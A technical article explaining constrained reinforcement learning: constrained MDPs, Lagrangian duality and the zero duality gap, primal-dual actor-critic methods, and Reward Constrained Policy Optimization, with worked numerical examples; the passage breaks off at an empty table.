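# Primal-Dual Methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning

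## Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions through trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The situation then changes and the cycle repeats. The agent learns by changing its behaviour to increase its total reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some ways of collecting reward do damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could break itself or the plant, or hurt someone nearby, while learning to assemble a new product.

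Researchers usually define such a task with two running totals, a reward that measures how well the agent does the job and a cost that measures the harm it causes. The aim is to maximise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, each describing everything about the situation that affects what happens next; a set of actions; a probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s; a reward for each step; and a probability distribution over the first state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

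The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for using it: it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite, and it favours quick results. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. 1 − γ can also be interpreted as the chance that the process ends at each step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to an average lifetime of about 100 steps.

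The return is a single number for the whole policy, and learning needs something finer. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same except that the first action is a, whatever π would have chosen. The difference between them is the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state. It averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so an action with a positive advantage is worth taking more often.

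The last piece is a record of where a policy spends its time. The discounted state distribution d^π(s) adds up the probabilities of being in state s at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, weights them by 1, γ, γ² and so on, and multiplies the total by 1 − γ so that the figures for all states sum to 1. (The letter is unlucky, since d alone will stand for the cost limit, but Achiam and colleagues use both.) With it, the gap between a new policy π′ and an old one π has an exact formula:

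J(π′) − J(π) = E[A^π(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with s from d^π′ and a from π′

This formula uses the old policy's advantages at states visited by the new policy, but the agent has run only the old policy. Much of the design of Constrained Policy Optimization is meant to work around this mismatch.

### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with a second signal, the cost c, and a limit d. The cost return has the same form as the reward return:

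J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, and the goal is to find the feasible policy with the largest J(π). Replacing r with c in the definitions of value and advantage gives the cost value and cost advantage. A positive cost advantage means that an action leads to more cost than the policy's average. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

Eitan Altman systematised the theory in his 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, and lists examples relevant to running a network, such as delays, losses and throughputs. Linear programming solves a CMDP exactly if there are few states and the transition probabilities are known. The unknowns are the discounted shares of time the agent spends on each state-action pair, and the reward and cost returns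 are both linear in those shares. This approach cannot handle robots and other high-dimensional systems, which the methods in later sections are designed for.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that the limit has to be on the same scale as the cost return, because many safety tasks set it on the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode has an undiscounted total of 1,000, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted total is just under 100. This agent would exceed a limit of 150 on the undiscounted scale but satisfy it on the discounted one.

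Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for setting a limit on harm rather than subtracting a penalty for it from the reward and running an ordinary algorithm, because nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to do harm, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a network in which at least half of the parameters must be zero. Finding a penalty that came within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach it in one. A limit also has units, so people can understand and debate it before training, but they can't tell what a penalty coefficient means until someone has trained with it.

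### One decision, fast or slow

Penalties are hard to tune, and in some problems no penalty works. The smallest such problem has a single decision between two actions. The action "fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, and "slow" has reward 0 and cost 0. The expected cost may not exceed 0.3.

Nothing follows the decision, so discounting has no effect, and a policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing fast. Its reward return and cost return both equal p. The best policy within the cost limit is therefore p = 0.3, with an expected reward of 0.3. Neither deterministic policy does as well, because always choosing fast breaks the limit and always choosing slow earns no reward.

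The optimal policy is random even though the agent knows everything about the problem and has no need to explore. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but an MDP with a limit on expected cost may not. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) credits this result to Altman's book.

Now drop the limit and charge a fixed penalty λ for each unit of cost. The penalised return is

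p − λp = (1 − λ)p

The penalised return is largest at p = 1 for any λ below 1, so the agent always goes fast and its expected cost is more than three times the limit. If λ is above 1, the maximum is at p = 0 and the agent always goes slow. At λ = 1, every p from 0 to 1 gives a penalised return of zero. The correct policy and always going fast then both maximise it, so solving the penalised problem does not identify the correct policy.

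Szepesvári works through an almost identical example with one state and two actions. With λ fixed, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic solution. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the constrained problem, solving the penalised one can produce the wrong policy even with the ideal λ. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the failure can be worse in a nonlinear problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a set level. There too, a coefficient below 1 gives a solution that exceeds the limit, and one above 1 reduces sin x to zero. But at exactly 1, the tied solutions don't include the right answer, whereas in the fast/slow example they do because the problem is linear.

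The same is true of longer problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between three locations. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two, and as much of the rest as possible in the third. The agent can solve the problem by choosing with equal probability between the two moves available at each location, but no fixed weighting of rewards for the three locations can ensure that it learns to do this.

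A random policy is awkward to defend in practice. Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability as concerns, with self-driving cars as one example. But requiring a deterministic policy gives up the entire reward of 0.3 in fast/slow, and in general even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

### Policy gradients and the actor-critic arrangement

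In most problems of interest the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ. Policy gradient methods improve it in small steps, each in the direction that raises the return fastest. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction:

∇J(θ) = E[A^π(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)] / (1 − γ), with s from d^π and a from π

In practice, the agent runs its policy for a while, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. For the fast/slow example, we can calculate the gradient by hand. If p is the logistic function of a single weight, the gradient of the penalised return is (1 − λ)p(1 − p), so its sign depends only on λ. With λ fixed at 0.5, the gradient is always positive, and a learner that starts at slow moves past p = 0.3 and continues towards p = 1.

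Advantage estimates made by adding up the rewards of whole episodes are right on average but very noisy, so learning is slow. An actor-critic method trains a second function, the critic, to predict the value V(s), while the policy is the actor. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the method computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), the difference between a new estimate of the value of s and the critic's prediction. It moves the prediction towards r + γV(s′) and uses δ as the advantage estimate in the actor's update. This reduces the noise and lets the method learn before an episode ends. But errors in the critic cause errors in the actor's updates, so Murphy advises giving the critic a higher learning rate than the actor. A second critic can predict costs in the same way.

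### Where the data come from

The gradient formula averages over states and actions that the current policy produces. These data are called on-policy, and strictly speaking the formula no longer applies to them once the policy changes. Off-policy methods can also learn from data that other policies collected, typically earlier versions of the same agent whose experience is stored in a buffer, but most of them still collect new data during training.

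*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline learning as training a policy on a fixed dataset, with no interaction with the environment until training is finished. The policy that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy. In the paper's medical example, a half-trained policy can't be allowed to treat patients, so the new policy is trained on treatment histories, and the behaviour policy is the physicians' own practice. Some authors call this setting "batch" learning, but Levine and colleagues avoid the term because it also describes methods that keep collecting new batches of data. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the constrained version as finding the feasible policy with the highest return, using only the dataset.

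The difference matters in practice when there is a limit on cost. An agent that chooses fast with probability p = 0.3 and slow otherwise observes the cost of fast in about three of every ten decisions, and can check its own cost return by counting. An offline learner whose dataset contains only slow decisions has no evidence about the cost of fast.

### Three demands that share the word "safe"

The weakest requirement is that the final policy satisfies the constraints, even if they were violated during training. This is often enough, because most successes of reinforcement learning have come from simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Ray and colleagues expect this to change, because complicated settings, and especially people, are hard to simulate well.

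An agent that learns in the real world needs feasible policies throughout training, because it runs every intermediate policy there. The average cost over training can hide violations. For example, a fast/slow learner that swings between p = 0 and p = 0.6 has a mean cost of 0.3 but breaks the limit half the time. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but judge the average a good measure on balance, and they report it alongside the reward and cost of the final policy.

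Some people take safety to mean that no harmful event ever happens. In one definition that Ray and colleagues cite, humans label each state as safe or unsafe, and the agent counts as safe only if it never enters an unsafe one. This requirement applies to every individual outcome, so a policy that keeps the expected cost within its limit can still fail it badly. At p = 0.3, the agent incurs the cost in three decisions out of ten on average, and over ten independent decisions it has a 97% chance of incurring it at least once. If costs are never negative, a CMDP can express the requirement by setting d = 0, because an expected cost of zero leaves no chance of harm. In the fast/slow example, the only feasible policy is then to always choose slow. Limits on risk, or on the cost in each state, are less drastic alternatives.

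Primal-dual methods seek the constrained optimum by alternating between two updates. One improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost. The other adjusts the multiplier λ, raising it while the cost return is above the limit and lowering it while the cost return is below. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, a primal-dual method that trains its actor and critic on the penalised reward r − λc and adjusts λ according to the measured constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, solves at each update for the best policy whose predicted cost return is within the limit. It searches only a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for data from the current policy to predict their performance. Tessler and colleagues prove, under assumptions, that RCPO converges to a feasible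 policy, while Achiam and colleagues claim that CPO comes near to satisfying the limit at every update.

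## Primal-dual optimisation: adjusting a penalty until the limit is met

In a primal-dual method, the user sets a limit in meaningful units and the algorithm searches for the corresponding penalty. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that choosing penalties by hand can be as hard as the learning problem. The right penalty depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know, and it is harder to find when there are several costs. Trying every combination of ten weights for each of three costs takes a thousand training runs, whereas a primal-dual method adjusts all three weights during a single run.

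Reward minus weighted cost is itself a reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy, and the method does not need a model of the environment.

The fast/slow example is a reason to doubt primal-dual methods, because no fixed penalty in it singles out the right policy. In their defence, a theorem shows that, under a mild condition, the best penalty gives exactly the same optimal value as the limit does. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this penalty singles out the right policy.

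### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian combines the reward return with the amount by which the cost return exceeds its limit:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed multiplier λ, the Lagrangian differs from the penalised return J(π) − λJ_C(π) only by λd, which is the same for every policy, so the same policies maximise both. The λd term matters when comparing different values of λ.

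The primal problem can be pictured as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L as negative as they like by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J(π). The best policy against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem, with reward return J*.

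The dual problem reverses the order. The opponent commits to λ, and the policy is the best reply to it:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

This is the dual function, and its value at every λ is an upper bound on J*, the highest return the agent can achieve within the limit. The constrained optimum has a cost return of at most d, so its Lagrangian is at least J* for every λ, and the maximum over all policies can't be lower. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and J*.

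In the fast/slow example, both returns equal p, the probability of choosing fast, and d = 0.3. The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ

For λ below 1, the best reply is to always choose fast (p = 1), so g(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ. For λ above 1, the best reply is to always choose slow (p = 0), so g(λ) = 0.3λ. The bound is 1 at λ = 0, 0.65 at λ = 0.5 and 0.6 at λ = 2. Its minimum is 0.3, at λ = 1, where the two lines meet. The constrained optimum is also 0.3, so the duality gap is zero.

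### The two updates

For any one policy, L is a straight line in λ. At each λ, the dual function equals the highest of these lines. This makes it convex, so a descent algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The dual function also has only one variable for each limit, however many weights the policy has.

To go downhill, the algorithm needs the slope of g. The best reply changes with λ, so the slope might seem hard to compute. But at a maximum, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on L, and only the direct effect of λ remains. (Optimisation theorists know this as Danskin's theorem and economists as the envelope theorem.) The slope is therefore d − J_C(π), where π is the best reply to λ, and the algorithm can estimate it by running the policy and adding up its costs. Primal-dual methods alternate between two steps:

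1. Improve the policy π on the reward r − λc, with λ held fixed.
2. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

Taking the maximum with zero prevents λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm.

Suppose the fast/slow learner starts with λ = 0 and η = 0.1 and finds the best policy in every round. At first it goes fast and exceeds the limit by 0.7, so λ rises by 0.07 a round. After 15 rounds, λ is 1.05 and the learner switches to slow. Its cost return is now 0.3 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.03 a round until it drops below 1 and the learner switches back. The multiplier settles near 1, but the policy keeps switching.

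Finding the best policy in every round needs a lot of computation, so most practical algorithms take one or a few gradient steps on the policy and then adjust λ. Paternain and colleagues trace this approach to work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz in 1958. Convergence proofs usually require λ to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy stays close to the best one for the current λ.

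### Why the gap is zero

Changing the order of a maximum and a minimum generally leaves a gap between the two results. There is no gap in well-behaved concave problems, but the return of a policy is not a concave function of its action probabilities. For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 only if it chooses "advance" in two successive states. A policy that always advances earns 1, and one that never does earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that advances with probability 0.5 in each state, so its expected return is 0.25. If the return were concave, it would be at least 0.5.

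The linear programme for small CMDPs avoids this difficulty, because its variables are visit frequencies, ρ(s, a) = d^π(s)π(a|s), instead of action probabilities. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in state s, the constrained problem is to choose ρ so as to

maximise Σ r(s, a)ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to

- Σ c(s, a)ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s, a)ρ(s, a), for every state s′
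- ρ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state and action

The equation in the middle requires the time spent in each state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. The solution also determines a policy, because π(a|s) is the share of visits to s in which the agent takes action a.

If we average the visit frequencies of the two policies from the example, the agent advances on half of its visits to the first state. All visits to the second state come from the policy that always advances, because the agent can reach that state only by advancing. The averaged frequencies therefore belong to a policy that advances with probability 0.5 in the first state and probability 1 in the second. This policy succeeds with probability 0.5, halfway between the two original policies, as an average should. In general, any average of visit frequencies belongs to some policy, and that policy's reward and cost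 returns are the averages of the original policies' returns.

If there are finitely many states and actions, the duality theorem for linear programmes completes the proof, and researchers usually credit this case to Altman's book. Paternain and colleagues prove the result for continuous states and actions as well, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy has a cost return strictly below the limit. Let v(x) be the highest reward return when the limit is x. They take the best policies for two limits and average their visit frequencies. The policy with these averaged frequencies has a cost return no higher than the average of the two limits, and its reward return is the average of the two rewards. The best policy for the average limit must do at least as well, so v is concave, even though the return is not concave in the policy.

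A plot of v(x) against x shows why this is enough. For a given λ, g(λ) is the height at x = d of the lowest straight line of slope λ that never passes below the curve. If v is concave, one of these lines touches the curve at d, and for that slope g(λ) = v(d) = J*. If the curve sagged at d, every such line would pass above it there, and the duality gap would be the distance at d between the curve and the lowest of these lines. In fast/slow, v(x) = x up to x = 1 and is flat from there on, so the line with slope 1 touches it at x = 0.3. This slope is also the rate at which the achievable reward rises with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would allow the agent to earn 0.01 more.

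### Strict feasibility and the size of the multiplier

The condition that some policy meets the limit with room to spare is strict feasibility, or Slater's condition. It also limits how large the optimal multiplier λ* can be. Suppose that a policy π̃ has a cost return of d − m, where m > 0 is its margin. The Lagrangian of π̃ at λ* is J(π̃) + λ*m. This can't exceed g(λ*), which equals J* because the gap is zero. Rearranging gives

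λ* ≤ (J* − J(π̃)) / m

In fast/slow, always going slow has a margin of 0.3 and no reward, so the bound is 0.3/0.3 = 1, which here equals λ*. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1 and the bound simplifies to 1/m. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives the bound in this form, and *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also derives an explicit bound from the reward of a strictly feasible policy. Algorithms use these bounds to keep λ within a fixed range. For example, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this after adjusting the bound for a bonus added to keep the policy random.

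Researchers tend to regard the condition as harmless. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls it mild because people usually know of a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. For example, a robot that stands still rarely hits anyone. But the bound on the penalty grows as the margin shrinks, so a limit that policies can barely meet may need a very large penalty.

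The condition fails for the strictest kind of safety, where costs are never negative and d = 0. No policy can then be under the limit, so the update can raise λ but never lower it. In fast/slow with d = 0, every λ of 1 or more minimises the dual function, so the set of optimal multipliers has no upper bound. With a continuous range of actions, there may be no optimal multiplier. For example, if the agent chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, with reward √x, cost x and d = 0, the dual function is 1/(4λ) for λ ≥ 0.5. This approaches the correct value of zero as λ grows but never reaches it, and the agent still moves a little under any finite penalty. If no policy can meet the limit, g falls without bound and λ keeps rising.

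### Policies with a limited number of weights

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for every policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ε of it, meaning that in each state the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities add up to at most ε. They prove that solving the dual problem over the network's policies then gives a value below J* by at most an amount proportional to ε. This bound also grows with the horizon, because small differences in action probabilities change where the agent ends up later. It also grows with the optimal multiplier of a slightly tightened problem, so it is again looser when the limit leaves little room to spare.

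They conclude that using a network loses almost nothing, but concede that most networks in use don't satisfy the assumption. For continuous actions, a network typically outputs the mean of a bell curve and sometimes its variance. A bell curve can't represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability.

Their convergence result also requires the learning algorithm to find, for every λ, a policy whose Lagrangian is within some δ of the best the network can do, and δ contributes directly to the final error. Nobody can guarantee a small δ for a large network trained by policy gradients. The zero duality gap removes one source of error from primal-dual methods, but not the difficulty of ordinary reinforcement learning.

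A grid-world experiment in the same paper separates these errors. An agent has to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter route crosses the unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the policy step exactly, the measured duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. Both versions learned to take the safe bridge. Forcing the policy to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike made it coarser, and the gap grew with the size of the groups. With the coarsest grouping, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

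### From lookup tables to limits on risk

Primal-dual methods were used in reinforcement learning before deep networks made them popular. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, used the envelope theorem to analyse a method with an actor, a critic and a multiplier. According to Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic*, this was the first actor-critic algorithm for constrained problems. Borkar's method kept a separate table entry for each state and limited the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted sum of costs.

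Tables become unmanageable when there are many states. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, replaced them with a formula that has adjustable weights, for discounted problems with several constraints. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, did the same for long-run averages. In tests on routing traffic through a network of queues with limits on average queue lengths, their algorithm converged to a feasible point.

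These algorithms update everything at once but at three speeds. The critic learns fastest, so the actor can treat its predictions as accurate. The actor is slower, and the multiplier slowest of all, so from the actor's point of view the penalty hardly moves. Panda and Bhatnagar write out the full loop for the long-run average setting. After each action, the algorithm

- computes the penalised cost of the step and the critic's prediction error,
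- uses that error to correct the critic and then the actor,
- updates a running average of each constraint cost, and
- moves each multiplier by a small multiple of the difference between that average and its limit.

Panda and Bhatnagar find that, even with the third speed, the number of samples needed grows with the required accuracy at the same rate as an earlier analysis found for actor-critic learning without constraints.

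Instead of limiting expected cost, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, limited either the probability of a very costly outcome or the average cost across a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The second limit also requires estimating where the worst outcomes begin, so their actor-critic methods update their variables at four different speeds. The methods assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. They also cap λ, and double the cap whenever λ settles at it. Setting the cap therefore requires no advance knowledge of the right penalty, which supporters of these methods claim as their practical advantage. In a simulated advertising problem, the method kept worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target.

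Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan, and Chow and colleagues, prove convergence to a locally optimal policy, one that small changes to its weights can't improve. Panda and Bhatnagar guarantee only a point where the gradient of the Lagrangian is close to zero. The zero-gap theorem is about the best reply over all policies. A local optimum of the Lagrangian can have a much lower value than g(λ), so the theorem does not turn these results into guarantees of reaching J*. The assumption about δ connects these results to the theorem.

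### When the dynamics are uncertain

The proof also depends on a single set of transition probabilities. Motors wear out and floors get slippery, so engineers often know only a range for these probabilities and may want the limit to hold in the worst case. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, show that the duality gap can then be greater than zero.

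Their counterexample has two states, home and away. The agent earns 1 for each step at home, but its discounted number of visits to away must reach a minimum, which is a cost limit with the sign reversed. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. It always returns home from away. The discount factor is 0.5.

The worst case for the reward is that attempts usually succeed, which takes the agent away from home, while the worst case for the requirement is that they usually fail. The two guaranteed returns therefore come from different dynamics. No single set of visit frequencies produces both, so the linear programme can no longer be used.

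Ma and colleagues evaluate their formulas for a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet, since even an agent that always tries to leave is guaranteed only 2/9. But the same formulas give a valid counterexample with a requirement of 0.1. The best policy then tries to leave with probability 0.42 and has a guaranteed reward of 1.727, while the minimum of the dual function is 1.755. The curve v sags, as in the picture of a problem with a gap.

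The gap here is under 2% of the reward. Ma and colleagues point out that a gap does not rule out convergence of a primal-dual algorithm to the best policy, but the usual reason for expecting convergence no longer applies. They also discuss an earlier proof by Zhang and colleagues that duality holds in robust problems if the agent draws one deterministic policy at random at the start and keeps to it. If we take the worst case separately for each drawn policy, an agent in the example that draws "always try to leave" with probability 0.45 and "always stay" otherwise has an average guaranteed reward of 1.755 and meets the requirement on average. But drawing a policy this way changes the problem, because the agent's behaviour now depends on a draw that it has to remember.

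Ma and colleagues do not use a multiplier. When a constraint is violated, their algorithm updates the policy to reduce the violation. When none is, it updates the policy to increase the reward. It also keeps a record of the best feasible policy so far. Its guarantee is also limited, because it allows an error that grows with the range of possible dynamics and does not disappear with more training.

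### An optimal multiplier is not yet a policy

Even with known dynamics and a gap of exactly zero, the theorem equates two values without guaranteeing that a policy which maximises the Lagrangian at λ* is feasible. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that these maximisers include every solution of the constrained problem, but they may include other policies too. In their example with three locations, the optimal multipliers are both 1, and the agent collects the same total whatever it does. Every policy is therefore a maximiser, and finding the right one is as hard as solving the original problem.

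If the maximiser is unique, it must be the constrained optimum. But the penalised problem always has a deterministic maximiser. If only a random policy can meet the limit optimally, there are therefore at least two maximisers, and at least one of them does not solve the constrained problem. Lu and colleagues note that a tie between maximisers can also leave the dual function without a gradient.

In fast/slow, the slope of g jumps from −0.7 to 0.3 at λ = 1, because always going fast exceeds the limit by 0.7 and always going slow stays 0.3 below it. Weighting fast by 0.3 and slow by 0.7 makes the two slopes cancel and gives the correct policy. This calculation requires both tied policies and their cost returns, which cannot be recovered from λ* = 1 alone. A learner that starts with this optimal multiplier has a policy gradient of zero, so if it begins by going fast 90% of the time, it will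 continue to do so, at three times the permitted cost.

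## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization: training on a penalised reward

Primal-dual methods use the cost both to show the policy which actions are costly at each step and to measure how far the policy is from the limit, which determines how the multiplier changes. When the limit applies to a discounted sum of costs, the same quantity can serve both purposes. But users often want to limit something else, such as the average torque of a robot's motors over an episode or the probability that a vehicle crashes. Tessler and colleagues designed RCPO for these cases. It trains the policy on a discounted cost and updates the multiplier using the quantity that the user wants to limit.

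### Why a critic cannot learn every constraint

A critic can correct its predictions after every step because values obey the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. The average cost of an episode does not fit this equation, because the discount factor γ is fixed and the weights in the average change at every step. With n steps left, the average over those steps is 1/n times the next cost plus (n − 1)/n times the average over the rest, and n isn't known in advance if a fall can end the episode early.

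The probability of a crash satisfies a Bellman equation with γ = 1 if a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. But a critic that discounts both rewards and costs at γ = 0.99 learns a different quantity, in which a crash after 100 steps counts only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

The alternative is to measure the constraint at the end of each episode and update the policy with this Monte Carlo estimate. Such estimates reintroduce the noise that a critic is meant to reduce, and they don't suit actor-critic methods that update after a few steps.

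The long-run average cost per step has its own Bellman equation, so the obstacle is narrower than it may seem. The equation subtracts the average cost ρ from each step's cost instead of discounting the future: V(s) = E[c − ρ + V(s′)]. Panda and Bhatnagar use an equation of this kind to train a critic on a penalised cost. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, use such equations to train separate neural-network critics for the reward and the cost. However, this equation is for tasks that continue indefinitely, whereas Tessler and colleagues constrain averages over finite episodes.

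### One pass through the algorithm

RCPO replaces the reward with the penalised reward r − λc. The value of a state under this reward is V(s) − λV_C(s), where V_C is the discounted cost value. Tessler and colleagues call the discounted cost a guiding penalty, because it guides the policy towards the limit without being the quantity under the limit. One ordinary critic can learn the whole penalised value. The algorithm repeats four steps:

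1. Run the current policy and record the reward r and cost c of each step.
2. Move the critic's prediction for s towards r − λc + γV̂(s′), where V̂ is the critic's current estimate of the penalised value.
3. Make an action more likely if this target was above the prediction, and less likely if it was below.
4. At the end of the episode, measure the constraint C and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

Suppose λ = 2 and γ = 0.99, and the critic predicts 10.5 for the current state and 10 for the next. An action that earns a reward of 1 with a torque of 0.3 has a penalised reward of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. The target is 0.4 + 9.9 = 10.3, which is below 10.5, so the action becomes less likely. With a torque of 0.1, the target would be 10.7 and the action would become more likely. If the average torque over the episode is 0.3 and the limit is 0.25, λ then rises by 0.05η. This update to λ needs fresh episodes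 from the current policy.

The method works with several standard actor-critic algorithms and adds very little to them. Tessler and colleagues used A2C, which updates the policy after short stretches of experience, and PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. If the limit is on a discounted sum of costs, the guiding penalty and the constraint are the same, and RCPO is an ordinary primal-dual actor-critic.

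A single critic's predictions depend on λ, so they go out of date whenever λ changes. In *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, Spooner and Savani (2020) keep separate critics for the reward and the cost and combine their predictions using the current λ.

### Why the critic is fastest and the multiplier slowest

Like earlier constrained actor-critic methods, RCPO updates the critic fastest, the actor more slowly, and the multiplier λ slowest. The critic is fastest so that its predictions keep up with the changing policy. If λ moved faster than the policy, it would keep rising while the policy was still adjusting to an earlier increase, and would end up too high.

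The theory requires step sizes that shrink over time. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that learning cannot stall before it reaches a solution, and the squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the actor's must also tend to zero, as must the ratio of the actor's to the critic's. For example, after k updates the step sizes could be 1/k for the multiplier, 1/k^0.8 for the actor and 1/k^0.6 for the critic.

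The experiments by Tessler and colleagues don't follow this order. The actor's learning rate was twice the critic's in both the robot tasks (0.0003 and 0.00015) and the grid world. Learning rates are only a rough guide to speed, because the two gradients have different scales, but the theorem doesn't cover these settings. The multiplier was by far the slowest in both cases. Its rate for the robots was 0.0000005 and shrank by only about 0.1% over a million updates.

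### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 2 in the RCPO paper states that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a fixed point where the policy is feasible. Its key assumption is that every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the real constraint. At a local minimum, no small change to the policy's weights reduces its discounted cost.

The proof considers the three update speeds in turn. The critic converges to the penalised value while the policy and λ barely change. The actor then converges to a local optimum of the penalised return while λ barely changes. If the policy at that optimum exceeds the constraint limit, λ rises. As λ grows, the penalty increasingly outweighs the reward, until the actor is in effect only minimising the guiding penalty. The actor then approaches a local minimum of that penalty. This minimum is feasible by assumption, so λ stops rising. The argument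 requires λ to have no upper limit.

Tessler and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a robot that has a limit on average torque. A policy that applies no torque is feasible, and it minimises both the average and the discounted torque. If gradient descent can reach such a policy from any starting weights, the assumption holds. They say that if the assumption fails, the algorithm may settle on an infeasible policy. The constraint then only discourages cost, and how strongly it does so depends on the largest λ allowed.

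The guarantee covers feasibility but not reward, so a useless policy can be a feasible fixed point. Suppose a robot has stopped moving and small changes to its policy's weights do not increase its reward. Its torque is zero, so λ falls to zero, and training can leave the policy unchanged.

The theorem also does not limit the cost during training. In the robot experiments, λ started at zero, so the agent initially learned with no penalty on torque, and λ could rise only after episodes had exceeded the limit.

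The proof also has a gap. It assumes that λ determines the point to which the policy converges, but in the fast/slow example this point jumps at λ = 1. The policy can therefore keep switching even though the only local minimum of the cost is feasible.

### A guiding penalty that points the wrong way

The assumption can fail when the guiding penalty and the constraint rank policies differently. Suppose a robot has to push a cart to a goal in 1,000 steps, with an average torque of at most 25% of the maximum, and can take either of two routes that earn the same reward. The first route starts with a steep ramp and needs full torque for the first 100 steps and none afterwards. The second is flat for 500 steps and then climbs for 500 steps at full torque.

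| Route | Average torque | Discounted torque, γ = 0.99 | Discounted torque, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
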